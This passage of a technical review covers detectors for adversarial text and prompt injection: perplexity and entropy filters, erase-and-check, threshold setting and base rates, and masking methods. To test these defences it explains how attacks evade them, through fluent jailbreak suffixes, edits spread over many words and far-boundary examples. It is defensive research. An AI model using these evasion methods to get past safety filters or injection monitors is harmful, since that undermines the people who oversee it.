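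*MELON* (2025) keeps the outside text but replaces the user's task with a neutral one that should need no tools, then reruns the agent and stores its tool calls. If a call in the original run closely resembles a stored one, the agent was probably following an instruction in the outside text, because the second run did not include the user's task. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a related method, AttriGuard, which reruns the agent for each proposed tool call with a version of the outside text that has less control over the agent.

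After a detector flags an input, the defender may want to find the injected passage. *PromptLocate* (2025) defines two scores that could help. One is how much the probability of the model's response drops when a segment is removed, and the other is the probability of that response when only that segment is present. The second score can reveal repeated instructions that the first misses. If an attacker writes the same instruction in two segments, removing either one may change little because the other remains, but each segment alone would still produce the response.

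### Adding up improbable tokens

A defender can also look for swings along the prompt without removing anything. A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

An early suffix attack, GCG, used gradients to choose tokens and tended to produce gibberish, so filters proposed in 2023 flagged prompts with high perplexity. Perplexity rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens, and it is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20. This test can miss a short suffix in a long prompt. If 40 ordinary tokens each have a probability of 1 in 20 and 20 suffix tokens each have a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 126. Some filters therefore split the prompt into short windows and use the highest perplexity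 of any window.

Unusual but harmless text causes false alarms. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, cites an early finding that filtering by perplexity alone could give a high false-alarm rate. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says that perplexity filters are likely to work only on attacks that people can't read, and that code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity.

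Fluent attacks are harder for these filters to catch. Some newer suffix attacks, such as AutoDAN, search for tokens that are effective and readable, and an injected sentence can be ordinary English. Lin and colleagues tested an older filter that removes each word and measures the change in perplexity. Its AUROC was between 0.19 and 0.33 on their five sets of injections, so it tended to rate clean prompts as more suspicious than attacked ones. When they instead inserted a meaningless token into mathematics questions, the same filter scored 0.93 with an 8-billion-parameter model, as high as UniGuardian.

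A newer approach looks for many small changes in a row. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, calculate the entropy of the model's prediction at each position, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. They compare it with the median entropy of the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model, and divide the difference by a measure of spread. If Zₜ is the result, they keep a running total

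Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Fifteen tokens with a Z of 0.8 bring the total to 12, although none of them is unusual alone. If the values alternate between 0.8 and −0.8, the total never exceeds 0.8. The last point at which the total was zero gives an estimate of where the suffix begins.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 ordinary prompts. They chose the ordinary prompts to match the perplexity of the fluent attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 on six language models. The best windowed filter for each model scored 0.77 to 0.91, and the running total scored 0.82 to 0.91.

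On LLaMA-2-7B, where the difference was largest, the running total had an F1 of 0.82 and the best windowed filter 0.74. Judging by the reported breakdown of alarms, both detected about five in six attacks, but the running total wrongly flagged about 22% of ordinary prompts and the windowed filter about 42%. On attacked prompts, the running total's alarms always came inside the suffix, while windowed filters often raised theirs in a window that also contained part of the request.

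The improvement comes mainly from adding up the evidence, not from using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept a running total of how improbable each token was, F1 rose to 0.87. They still prefer entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it. Token probabilities can reveal even fairly fluent suffixes if the detector adds them up over enough tokens. These tests cover only machine-optimised suffixes added to a user's prompt. A short injected sentence that reads like the text around it may cause no lasting shift in entropy.

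### Erasing tokens with a guarantee

Erase-and-check, from Kumar and colleagues, can guarantee that it detects certain attacks. It uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to d tokens, it checks the full prompt, then erases the last token and checks again, repeating this until it has erased d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

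Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request P, and an attacker appends 20 tokens that make it look safe. With d = 20, one of the versions the filter checks is P itself, so the method rejects the prompt. This holds for any suffix of up to 20 tokens, even if the attacker knows the defence. The method is therefore guaranteed to catch a share of attacked prompts at least equal to the filter's accuracy on the original harmful requests. On a standard set of such requests, this accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a trained DistilBERT classifier.

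The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms. The method rejects a prompt if the filter labels any version of it harmful, so each extra version adds another chance of rejecting a safe prompt. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" sounds much more harmful without its last few words. Kumar and colleagues therefore included shortened safe prompts when they trained DistilBERT. With up to 20 tokens erased, the method accepted 98% of safe prompts with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2.

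The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives approximate numbers for a prompt of 100 tokens and an attack of up to 20 tokens.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | How the number of versions grows | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| at the end | in proportion to d | 21 |
| in one block anywhere | in proportion to n × d | up to about 2,000 |
| scattered anywhere | in proportion to nᵈ | more than 10²⁰ |

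A complete check against scattered tokens is therefore possible only for very small d. The guarantee applies only if the prompt still contains the original request, so it does not cover a request that the attacker has reworded. It also does not help when the filter would accept the original request. For instance, a filter trained on dangerous requests may classify an injected instruction to forward an email as harmless.

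Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and detected more than 90% of GCG attacks, in about 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another repeatedly erases the token whose removal most increases the filter's score for "harmful", and reached the same detection rate after nine rounds. This resembles the word-removal test, but it keeps each erasure and continues from the shortened text, so it can undo an attack that no single removal would reveal.

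## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

Defenders usually set the alarm threshold using only clean inputs. They choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α, run the detector on a sample of clean inputs, and set the threshold so that a fraction α of the scores lie above it. With 1,000 clean inputs and an α of 5%, the threshold falls between the 50th and 51st highest scores.

A different sample of clean inputs would give a slightly different threshold. With n clean inputs and a target false-alarm rate of α, the actual rate has a standard error of about √(α(1 − α)/n). For α = 5%, that is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 inputs and 2.2 with 100. Stricter targets need much more data, because at α = 0.1% the single highest score out of 1,000 determines the threshold.

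A defender who has examples of attacks can instead choose a threshold that gives a target detection rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) did this for detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls. They set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new attacks from the same benchmark, one detector caught only 68%.

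The last step is to check the threshold on data from another source. Khan and P set thresholds for the Laya model to give 5% false alarms on 346 familiar items. On 220 new items, those thresholds gave the following rates.

| Signal | False alarms on new data, fine-tuned Laya | False alarms on new data, released Laya |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting every option name | 8% | 6% |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 14% | 7% |
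| Low confidence | 15% | 4% |
| Reversing the order of the options | 18% | 8% |

With samples this small, chance could explain a rise from 5% to 8%, but hardly one to 14% or more. The model's own mistakes may explain part of the larger increases. The fine-tuned version answered 93.6% of the familiar items correctly but only about 77% of the new ones, so many of its answers deserved suspicion. The released version lost less accuracy, and its false-alarm rates in the table rose less. (Another signal still reached 15% on that version.)

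Abbasi and colleagues found much larger shifts. When they tested a detector on a field of work whose tools it had never seen, its false-alarm rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. They then used 200 unlabelled sessions from the new field to reset the threshold, so that the detector flagged the same share of sessions as it had before the change of field. This reduced the average false-alarm rate to 22–31%. But for another detector, the same reset would cut the detection rate to 12–27% if 2% of sessions were attacks. Using clean inputs from the new source to set the threshold is safer.

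### How many alarms are real

Even a threshold that keeps its promised false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

At its default threshold, WDR detected 95.2% of adversarial reviews and wrongly flagged 10.5% of ordinary ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 incoming reviews are adversarial. The detector catches 95 of them and also flags about 1,040 of the 9,900 ordinary reviews, so only 8.4% of its alarms are real. The more cautious threshold detected 98.4% of adversarial reviews and wrongly flagged 17.7% of ordinary ones. In the same example, it catches three more attacks but adds about 710 false alarms, which lowers the share of real alarms to 5.3%.

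| Share of inputs that are adversarial | Real alarms, default threshold | Real alarms, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90.1% | 84.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 50.2% | 38.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Mosca and colleagues report a precision of 92.5% at the default threshold, which is higher than any figure in the table. This matches the average precision over both classes on balanced data, where 90.1% of the texts that WDR flags are adversarial and 94.9% of the texts it passes are ordinary. The published figure is therefore higher than the share of alarms that are real, even when half the inputs are attacks.

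Mosca and colleagues also suggest that the cautious threshold is especially suitable when attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. The second condition makes sense, but the rarity of attacks is a reason against lowering the threshold. Lowering it adds about two false alarms for each extra attack caught on balanced data, about 220 when one input in 100 is an attack, and about 2,250 when one in 1,000 is.

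Half of all alarms are real when πD equals (1 − π)F. For a detector that catches nearly everything, the false-alarm rate then has to be about as low as the base rate. If one input in 100 were adversarial, WDR would need a false-alarm rate just below 1%. A stricter threshold can lower the rate that far, but the detector then misses more attacks. When Mozes and colleagues limited false alarms to about 1%, their word-frequency detector caught only 33.6% of the IMDb reviews altered by the attack it detected least well. With one attack in 100 inputs, about a quarter of that detector's alarms would be real, three times WDR's share.

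Computer security has long faced this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the base-rate argument in intrusion detection to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and says the field still has no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall, and relating false positives to the number of harmless inputs so that readers can see how much work the false alarms would create.

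AUROC doesn't measure the workload that alarms create because it doesn't depend on the base rate. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, yet with attacks in 2% of sessions it would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, about 12 false ones for every real one. Precision also depends on the kind of ordinary input. The same detector flagged 12% of plainly harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the ordinary sessions were plainly harmless and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

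### Why ordinary text causes swings

For word-removal detectors, the hard negatives are texts whose label depends on a word or two. Negation is the clearest example, since removing "not" from "not worth seeing" reverses the meaning and should swing a good classifier's score.

In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) measured this dependence in unaltered sentences. They used a language model to propose plausible replacements for a word or phrase, then recorded the variance of a classifier's score on a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", none of ten replacements for "gorgeous" changed the score, so the variance was zero. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", replacing "funny" gave scores from −1 for "bleak" to +1 for "honest", with a variance of 0.58. Changing any of three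 parts of that sentence could flip its label.

The two sentences are about equally short, so length alone does not explain the difference. Hahn and colleagues studied 445 sentences from film reviews. The most sensitive sentences mixed positive and negative phrases, and length had no measurable effect once the researchers controlled for this mixture. They did not compare single sentences with 200-word reviews, in which other words usually repeat the verdict. Sensitivity calculated from people's labels correlated strongly (0.85) with sensitivity calculated from the classifier's labels. A better classifier would therefore still show many of these swings, because they come from the language itself.

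One word is often enough to predict the label of a short review. *Out of Order* (2020) estimates that the most important word alone is enough for at least 60% of the SST-2 development set. Removing that word wouldn't always change the label, because the rest of the sentence may support the same one.

Attacked short reviews often depend on one word as well. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) ran TextFooler against BERT and found that 49.2% of the successful attacks on short film reviews changed only one word, compared with 17.0% on AG's News. So an unaltered review and an attacked one can both show a single large swing. They also found that 95% of the words in the classifier's vocabulary could each change the label of at least 6.5% of correctly classified sentences when substituted in the most damaging position, though the test ignored meaning and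 grammar. One likely reason so many words can do this is that some sentences have a decisive word, and replacing it with almost anything changes the label.

Other swings come from false associations a classifier has learned. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) reports experiments on a toxicity classifier in which inserting one of the model's most influential terms into a harmless comment raised the probability of "toxic" by 41% on average. According to the paper, such models can learn to treat words for minority groups as signs of toxicity, so a detector might raise more false alarms on honest comments that mention those groups.

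### Attacks and ordinary mistakes

A classifier can wrongly call a comment toxic because of one word, even when no attacker is involved. Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, argue that detectors recognise difficult inputs like this one but cannot measure intent. In the usual test, the model gets every adversarial input wrong and most ordinary inputs right, so a detector can do well just by spotting inputs the model is likely to get wrong.

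Experiments on images support this view. In *AdvCheck* (2023), existing detectors flagged about 70% of the unattacked images that a classifier got wrong, including some with simulated bad weather. The paper's own detector flagged up to 97%, which it reports as a success. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) deliberately uses the same score to detect both natural and adversarial errors. The score is the difference between the class probabilities for an image and for a transformed copy.

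Whether text detectors behave the same way matters because ordinary mistakes can far outnumber attacks. BERT's accuracy on IMDb was 90.9% in the TextFooler study. At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 reviews would therefore include 100 adversarial reviews and about 900 ordinary ones that BERT misclassified. If a detector flagged 70% of those mistakes, as the image detectors did, they would cause about 630 alarms. Mosca and colleagues don't report separate false-alarm rates for ordinary texts that the classifier got right and wrong. Testing the two groups separately would show how much of WDR's signal comes from tampering. Until then, it is safer to treat an alarm as a sign that the classifier may be wrong than as evidence that someone has edited the text.

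### The cost of checking every input

For a 200-word text, WDR needs 201 runs of the classifier, while Tuck and Verma's GPS needs 21 if it masks 20 words or six if it masks five. A service that receives 100,000 such texts a day would need about 20 million runs with WDR and 600,000 with the five-word version of GPS. GPS also needs a gradient computation for each text, which a defender who can only read the model's scores can't do.

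That defender could run a quick check first, then remove words one at a time only in the texts it flags. If the first check took two runs and flagged 10% of texts, the defender would need about 22 runs per text on average. But the second check cannot catch an attack that the first one missed, so the first threshold should be loose enough to miss few attacks.

### After an alarm

The defender can reject a flagged input, send it to a person or try to correct it. Automatic rejection is quick and easy, but at a base rate of 1%, rejecting every text WDR flags would turn away about 11 legitimate texts for every attack. Rejection is therefore worthwhile only if the average attack does more than about 11 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate text. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly notes that a callback before a large money transfer may justify more false alarms than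 blocking routine calls. It also suggests checking only at high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be a larger share of the inputs.

A human reviewer doesn't need to know whether anyone has tampered with a text. Word-substitution attacks try to preserve the meaning for human readers, so the reviewer can supply the right label, which also fixes ordinary mistakes. The difficulty is the number of alarms. If each took two minutes to check, the 1,135 alarms from 10,000 reviews would take about 38 hours, or 24 minutes for each attack found. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the same problem with a detector for malicious computer commands. When its developers checked the alarms, they found far more false positives than they had expected, and they warned that these would flood analysts and hide the real attacks.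 Reviewing the highest scores first would help a small team, though some attacks would then wait or go unseen.

Automatic correction avoids the queue but can make right answers wrong. Echauz and colleagues show this with an idealised two-class model that is right 93% of the time. Their detector, designed for equal numbers of right and wrong answers, flags every input close to the decision boundary. Reversing the label of every flagged input lowers accuracy to 79%. Their formulas imply that the detector flags about 26% of ordinary inputs and that the original label is right for roughly three-quarters of those flagged.

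Replacing suspicious words is gentler than reversing the label, since an honest text may keep its label afterwards. Shen and colleagues' TextShield corrects the texts it flags in this way. In the IMDb results given earlier, it raised BERT's accuracy on reviews attacked with TextFooler from 28.0% to 86.5%, a gain of 58.5 points, and lowered it on ordinary reviews from 92.3% to 88.3%, a loss of 4.0. If a share π of the reviews are attacked, correction improves overall accuracy only when

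58.5π > 4.0(1 − π),

which means that more than 6.4% of reviews must be attacked. In the AG's News results given earlier, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 89.5% under attack and fell by 0.6 points on ordinary items, so correction pays off there above about 1.3%.

Echauz and colleagues therefore propose changing the model's decisions during an attack campaign, when a large share of the inputs are adversarial. The overall alarm rate can help reveal a campaign. With WDR's default threshold, the rate would be 10.5% without attacks and 19% if a tenth of the inputs were adversarial, a difference far too large to be chance in a sample of 1,000 inputs. If 1% were adversarial, the rate would be 11.3%, and an increase that small could easily be chance in a sample of that size. A change in the ordinary inputs can also raise the alarm rate, as it did for Laya, so someone should look at a sample of the flagged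 texts before starting to change the model's decisions.

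## Edits that leave no large swing

An attacker can defeat the word-removal test by making more edits than the attack needs.

In the invented example below, the effects of edits on the margin add up, and removing an edited word exactly cancels that edit's effect. The wrong class starts with a margin of −4. Two edits add 2.5 and 2.0, which raises the margin to 0.5 and flips the label. The attacker then makes two more edits that add 2.0 each, which raises it to 4.5. The table gives this margin, with the probability of the wrong class in brackets.

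| Word removed | After two edits | After four edits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 (62%) | 4.5 (98.9%) |
| the 2.5-point edit | −2.0 (12%) | 2.0 (88%) |
| a 2.0-point edit | −1.5 (18%) | 2.5 (92%) |

After two edits, removing either one restores the right label, but after four, no single removal does. Each edit still moves the margin by 2.0 or 2.5, while the largest fall in probability shrinks from 50 percentage points to 11. A detector that uses probabilities therefore loses most of its signal. Using margins preserves the signal, but the detector then has to distinguish it from the swings that occur in unaltered texts. Removing "worst" from the unaltered film review, for example, moved the margin by 3.46.

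WDR uses margins, and its sorted list for the four-edit text would begin 2.0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5. Negative values at the front of the list pushed Mosca and colleagues' detector towards an alarm, and this list has none. The attacker can also shrink the swings in the margin by spreading the change over more words. Seventeen edits that shift the margin by 0.5 each also bring it to 4.5, and no single removal then moves it by more than 0.5.

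The effects of real edits don't always add up. Some edits work only together, as "tough" and "silly" did in the film review. Others duplicate each other. If each of two edits is enough on its own, removing one may barely move even the margin. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted this kind of redundancy in 28 test cases. An instruction told a model to label a routine medical note as needing immediate care if it contained at least one of two or three code words, such as "velvet". Delaunay then removed many combinations of words and tried to recover the either-or rule from the scores. This worked in 89.3% to 100% of cases with log-odds, which equal the margin when there are two classes, but in only 57.1% to 82.1% with probabilities. The experiment was about explaining a model's answers, not detecting attacks, but a detector that uses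 probabilities has the same difficulty.

### The near-boundary shortcut

Standard attacks rarely make more edits than they need, because they stop as soon as the label flips. Yin and colleagues examined how much detectors depend on this. They began with RDE, a detector that Yoo, Jang and colleagues designed to work without attack examples in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022). RDE takes the vector that the classifier computes for each training text just before its final decision, compresses it to 100 numbers and fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. It flags a new text whose vector is improbable for the predicted class.

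Yin and colleagues found that the adversarial inputs RDE caught had a small gap between the probabilities of the two leading classes, while those it missed had a large gap. They saw a similar pattern with a second detector.

Their results for a much simpler detector are perhaps stronger evidence. This detector flags the predictions with the lowest confidence, so it would miss most of the confident hijacked answers in the Laya study. Against standard TextFooler attacks on BERT, its AUROC was between 0.836 and 0.975 on four datasets. RDE did no better on any of them, and neither did DIST, which Yin and colleagues built from the distances between a text and its nearest training examples in each class.

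To remove the shortcut, Yin and colleagues made the attacks continue until

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and p(f(x*) | x*) ≥ ε,

where x is the original text, x* the edited one, f the predicted class and p its probability. They set ε to 0.9 for SST-2, Yelp and AG's News, and to 0.7 for SNLI, in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. These values made the average confidence on far-boundary examples about the same as on ordinary texts. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of 2.2, so the four-edit text in the invented example qualifies and the two-edit text does not.

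A far-boundary example doesn't always contain more edits than a standard one. In a post about American football, changing "rock" to "trembles" flipped the label with 57% confidence, and also changing "still" to "again" raised the confidence to 95%. But in a news item about video game awards, the standard attack changed "Video" to "tv" and reached 57%, while the longer search changed only "Game" to "play" and reached 90%.

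The longer search hinders the attacker only a little. TextFooler needed between 4% and 19% more queries per text, depending on the dataset. Its success rate fell from 96.7% to 91.4% on SNLI, from 81.4% to 77.4% on AG's News, and by less than half a percentage point on the other two datasets. BAE's success rate fell more, from 64.0% to 51.3% on SNLI.

Paid workers also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well 50 edited texts from each of three attacks kept the original meaning. The average was nearly as high for the far-boundary examples, falling from 3.96 to 3.90 on SST-2 and from 4.11 to 4.08 on Yelp. An automatic checker found only slightly more grammatical errors in them.

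Another check suggests that some apparent detection failures are really failed attacks, because the edit changed the review's actual sentiment. Workers relabelled reviews that standard attacks had edited. They judged that the sentiment had changed in 36% to 60% of the reviews that Yin and colleagues' own detector missed, compared with 13% to 23% of those it caught. In one review, an attack had changed "bright sheen" to "bad sheen". A classifier that labels this sentence negative is right, so there is no error to detect. Searching for edits that give high confidence may well produce more such texts, since changing the actual sentiment is an easy way to make the classifier confident.

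### How much the detectors lose

The table gives detection rates against TextFooler on BERT, with thresholds that allow 10% false alarms. The first figure in each cell is for the standard attack and the second is for far-boundary examples. ADDMU is Yin and colleagues' own detector.

| Detector | SST-2 | AG's News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64.0% → 31.2% | 95.2% → 82.0% | 73.9% → 66.0% | 56.7% → 26.8% |
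| RDE | 62.9% → 31.9% | 96.0% → 71.9% | 72.0% → 31.5% | 46.3% → 43.1% |
| DIST | 64.0% → 20.7% | 94.5% → 66.6% | 73.8% → 54.8% | 37.2% → 27.2% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% → 62.0% | 99.2% → 97.5% | 78.7% → 72.8% | 68.9% → 53.6% |

RDE misses more than twice as many attacks on Yelp as before, and DIST catches only a third as many on SST-2. FGWS, which checks for rare words instead of closeness to the boundary, performs almost as well as before.

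Yin and colleagues say that existing detectors do "worse than random guess" on far-boundary examples. This claim rests on an unequal comparison. They use an F1 of 50% as the standard for guessing, which is what a coin flip achieves by flagging half of all inputs. But their thresholds let the detectors flag only 10% of ordinary inputs. If f is the false-alarm rate and t the detection rate, then on balanced data

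F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f).

At a false-alarm rate f of 10%, F1 is below 50% whenever the detection rate is below about 37%. Random guessing at the same false-alarm rate would detect 10% of the attacks, for an F1 of 16.7%. RDE detected 31.9% of the far-boundary examples from SST-2, about three times as many as guessing would, and its F1 was 45.0%. Its AUROC was 0.815, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

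RDE did fall below chance in a different experiment, where the target was a small LSTM network. Its F1 against standard TextFooler attacks was 15.6%, which implies it detected about 9% of them. On the far-boundary versions, F1 rose to 24.0%. Distance from the boundary therefore explains little of RDE's failure on this network.

The practical loss is still serious. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms for any real service, so it can fall only slightly while the detection rate at a usable threshold halves. This also helps explain why Yoo and colleagues found a milder problem. When they continued TextFooler and PWWS past the flip on IMDb reviews, RDE's AUROC fell by about 0.03 to 0.06. Yin and colleagues call the problem more severe, but RDE's AUROC fell by a similar 0.01 to 0.07 in their TextFooler tests. The largest losses are in the detection rate,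 which Yoo and colleagues did not give for the longer attacks.

As a remedy, Yoo and colleagues briefly retrained the classifier to be unsure about 80 adversarial texts already detected, all from standard attacks. RDE's AUROC on the longer attacks then recovered by 0.01 to 0.025, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed.

The shortcut still partly works on far-boundary examples. On those from TextFooler, the low-confidence detector had an AUROC between 0.751 and 0.915. The average confidence of these examples may match that of ordinary texts, but the model classifies most ordinary texts with even higher confidence. An attack that aimed for a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.9 would be a harder test.

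### Masking many words at random

ADDMU combines two measures of how unsure the classifier is. The first, data uncertainty, disturbs the text. ADDMU makes N copies of it, masks each token with a fixed probability, and computes

DU(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − p_y(xᵢ)),

where y is the class predicted for the unmasked text and p_y(xᵢ) is its probability on copy i. For sentiment and news, Yin and colleagues used 100 copies, 25 each with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the tokens masked on average. For SNLI, they used 25 copies at 10%.

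The second measure, model uncertainty, disturbs the classifier. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal units, normally only during training. ADDMU leaves it on, runs the text M times and measures how much the probabilities vary:

MU(x) = (1/C) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − p̄ᵢ)².

Here C is the number of classes, pᵢⱼ is the probability of class i in run j, and p̄ᵢ is its average over the runs. For BERT, M was 10 and dropout switched off 20% of the units.

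The two measures have different scales, so ADDMU converts each into a p-value, the share of ordinary texts with at least as high a value:

q_d(x) = P(DU of an ordinary text ≥ DU(x)),

q_m(x) = P(MU of an ordinary text ≥ MU(x)).

It estimates both from a sample of clean training texts. Fisher's method then adds their logarithms:

log q = log q_m + log q_d.

The lower the sum of the logarithms of the two p-values, the more suspicious the text. If the p-values of ordinary texts are independent, −2 times this sum (with natural logarithms) follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and a text in the highest 5% on both measures has a combined p-value of 1.7%. The measures are unlikely to be independent, since both depend on how close the text is to the decision boundary, but a defender can avoid assuming independence by setting the threshold from the scores of ordinary texts.

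Yin and colleagues report that ADDMU beats previous methods by 3.6 AUROC points (hundredths) on standard attacks and 6.0 on far-boundary examples. These figures roughly match its average lead over RDE across four attacks and four datasets with BERT. Its average lead over the best rival in each of those 16 combinations is smaller, about 2.0 points on standard attacks and 5.0 on far-boundary examples. Part of ADDMU's lead may come from tuning, because they chose its settings using 100 attacked texts from each dataset but took RDE's settings from the original RDE paper.

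Random masking seems to account for much of the improvement on three of the datasets. On far-boundary examples from TextFooler, data uncertainty alone detected 97.2% on AG's News, 70.1% on Yelp and 55.4% on SST-2, far more than RDE. On SNLI, it detected only 31.6%, while model uncertainty alone detected 60.2%, more than the combination of the two. SNLI sentences average about eight words, so masking even one can remove something essential. Averaging RDE's score over masked copies also raised its detection rate, from 31.5% to 61.5% on Yelp and from 71.9% to 90.8% on AG's News.

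The invented example shows why masking several words at once can detect edits that removing one word at a time misses. If the other words stay in place, removing any three of the four edits restores the right label, with a margin of −1.5 or −2.0. But random masks also remove words that support the right class. If the right class's initial lead of 4 comes from eight unedited words worth 0.5 each, and ADDMU masks each word with a probability of 40%, the right class comes out ahead in about 11% of the copies. The probability that this happens at least once in 25 copies is about 94%.

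An honest text can have the same margin of 4.5 if it has nine words worth 0.5 each, all supporting the predicted class. No mask can reverse its label. The average margin after masking is 2.7 for both texts, so the average can't distinguish them. But the attacked text's margin varies much more between masked copies because the text contains large opposing effects. At this masking rate, the attacked text's data uncertainty is about 0.17, compared with 0.08 for the honest text.

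An honest review with strong praise and many small complaints could have the same mixture of effects as the attacked text, and would then get the same score. Hahn and colleagues also found such sentences the most sensitive to single replacements. If the attacker uses seventeen 0.5-point edits instead of four large ones, the share of reversed copies falls from 11% to roughly 1%. Random masking therefore works best against a moderate number of strong edits.

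ADDMU's main drawbacks are the computation and model access it requires. Its two measures need at least 110 runs of BERT per text for sentiment and news, while WDR needs about 20 for a typical SST-2 sentence and about 150 for a Yelp review. The defender must also be able to switch on dropout, which a company that sells only a model's answers is unlikely to allow.

### Choosing which words to mask together

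A defender can reduce the number of classifier runs by masking the most suspicious words together. RTD-Guard, the detector that Zhu and colleagues compared with WDR, uses a language model trained to recognise words that another model has swapped into a sentence. It masks the five tokens most likely to be replacements and flags the text if the predicted class's probability changes by more than 30 percentage points (a squared change above 0.09). This takes two runs of the classifier and one of the language model.

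In the four-edit example, removing one edit changes the probability by at most 11 points, which is too little to raise an alarm. Masking two edits lowers it from 98.9% to 50% or 62%, which is enough, even though the right class still doesn't lead. RTD-Guard could therefore detect the attack after finding only half of the edits. Against seventeen 0.5-point edits, masking five would lower the probability by only 11 points, and the attack would go undetected.

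How the detector chooses words becomes more important as it masks more of them. Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with a detector that masks the words with the largest gradients. When they masked more words, the gradient method wrongly flagged more ordinary texts because it removed the words that carried their meaning, while RTD-Guard's F1 stayed stable or improved. RTD-Guard masks the words that look most out of place, which in an ordinary text are often names or rare terms that seldom affect the label.

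With five masked tokens, RTD-Guard caught 96.3% to 100% of the attacks in each of twelve tests, at a 10% false-alarm rate. All twelve tests used standard attacks, so its performance on far-boundary examples is unknown. A longer search by the attacker may help RTD-Guard if it leaves more odd words to find, but four words that suit the context could escape detection.

The same redundancy occurs when an attacker plants instructions in a long prompt. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) try to find the passages responsible for a model's answer after an attack. They describe a prompt in which an injected command and an ordinary sentence each lead the model to give the same release date, so removing either one changes little.

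TracLLM builds on Shapley values, which average how much a passage raises the answer's probability when added to different sets of other passages. Suppose the probability is 0.9 with either or both of two passages and 0.1 with neither. Removing one passage from the full prompt leaves the probability at 0.9. But if the passages are added in random order, the first raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 0.4. TracLLM averages only the largest increases, for example the top 20%, which gives both passages a score of 0.8. To save computation, it scores groups of passages, keeps the higher-scoring half and splits those groups further.

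TracLLM found 89% of the malicious passages in one set of attacks on a question-answering system, but it also gives high scores to benign passages that support the answer. It can help an investigator who already suspects an attack, but a high score alone is a poor reason to raise an alarm.

### Whether WDR would fail

Yin and colleagues cite WDR but did not test it. Later comparisons, including those by Zhu and colleagues and in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, use standard attacks. No published study appears to have tested WDR, or any other detector that removes single words, on far-boundary examples or on edits deliberately spread over many words.

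The losses of RDE and DIST don't settle whether WDR would also fail on far-boundary examples, because a confident wrong answer need not depend on redundant edits. The edited film review had a confidence of 0.982, well above the 0.9 that Yin and colleagues required, yet removing either "tough" or "silly" restored the right label. With two classes and a confidence of exactly 0.9, undoing one edit would restore the right label if it shifted the gap between the two logits by more than 2.2. At 0.99, the shift would have to be more than 4.6. WDR might therefore catch many far-boundary examples at a confidence of 0.9 and far fewer at 0.99.

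A useful test would raise the required confidence in steps and record the lowest margin that any single removal produces. It should also retrain WDR on the resulting texts. A list that begins 2.0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and then jumps to 4.5 has no negative values, but a retrained detector could learn to recognise several low values in a row. It would then have to tell these lists from those of honest reviews with a few strongly worded judgements. Such reviews already cause many of WDR's false alarms on short texts.

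## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

WDR's published detection rates come from attacks that ignore the detector. An adaptive attacker adds a second condition to the search and looks for an edited text x′ with

f(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) ≤ τ,

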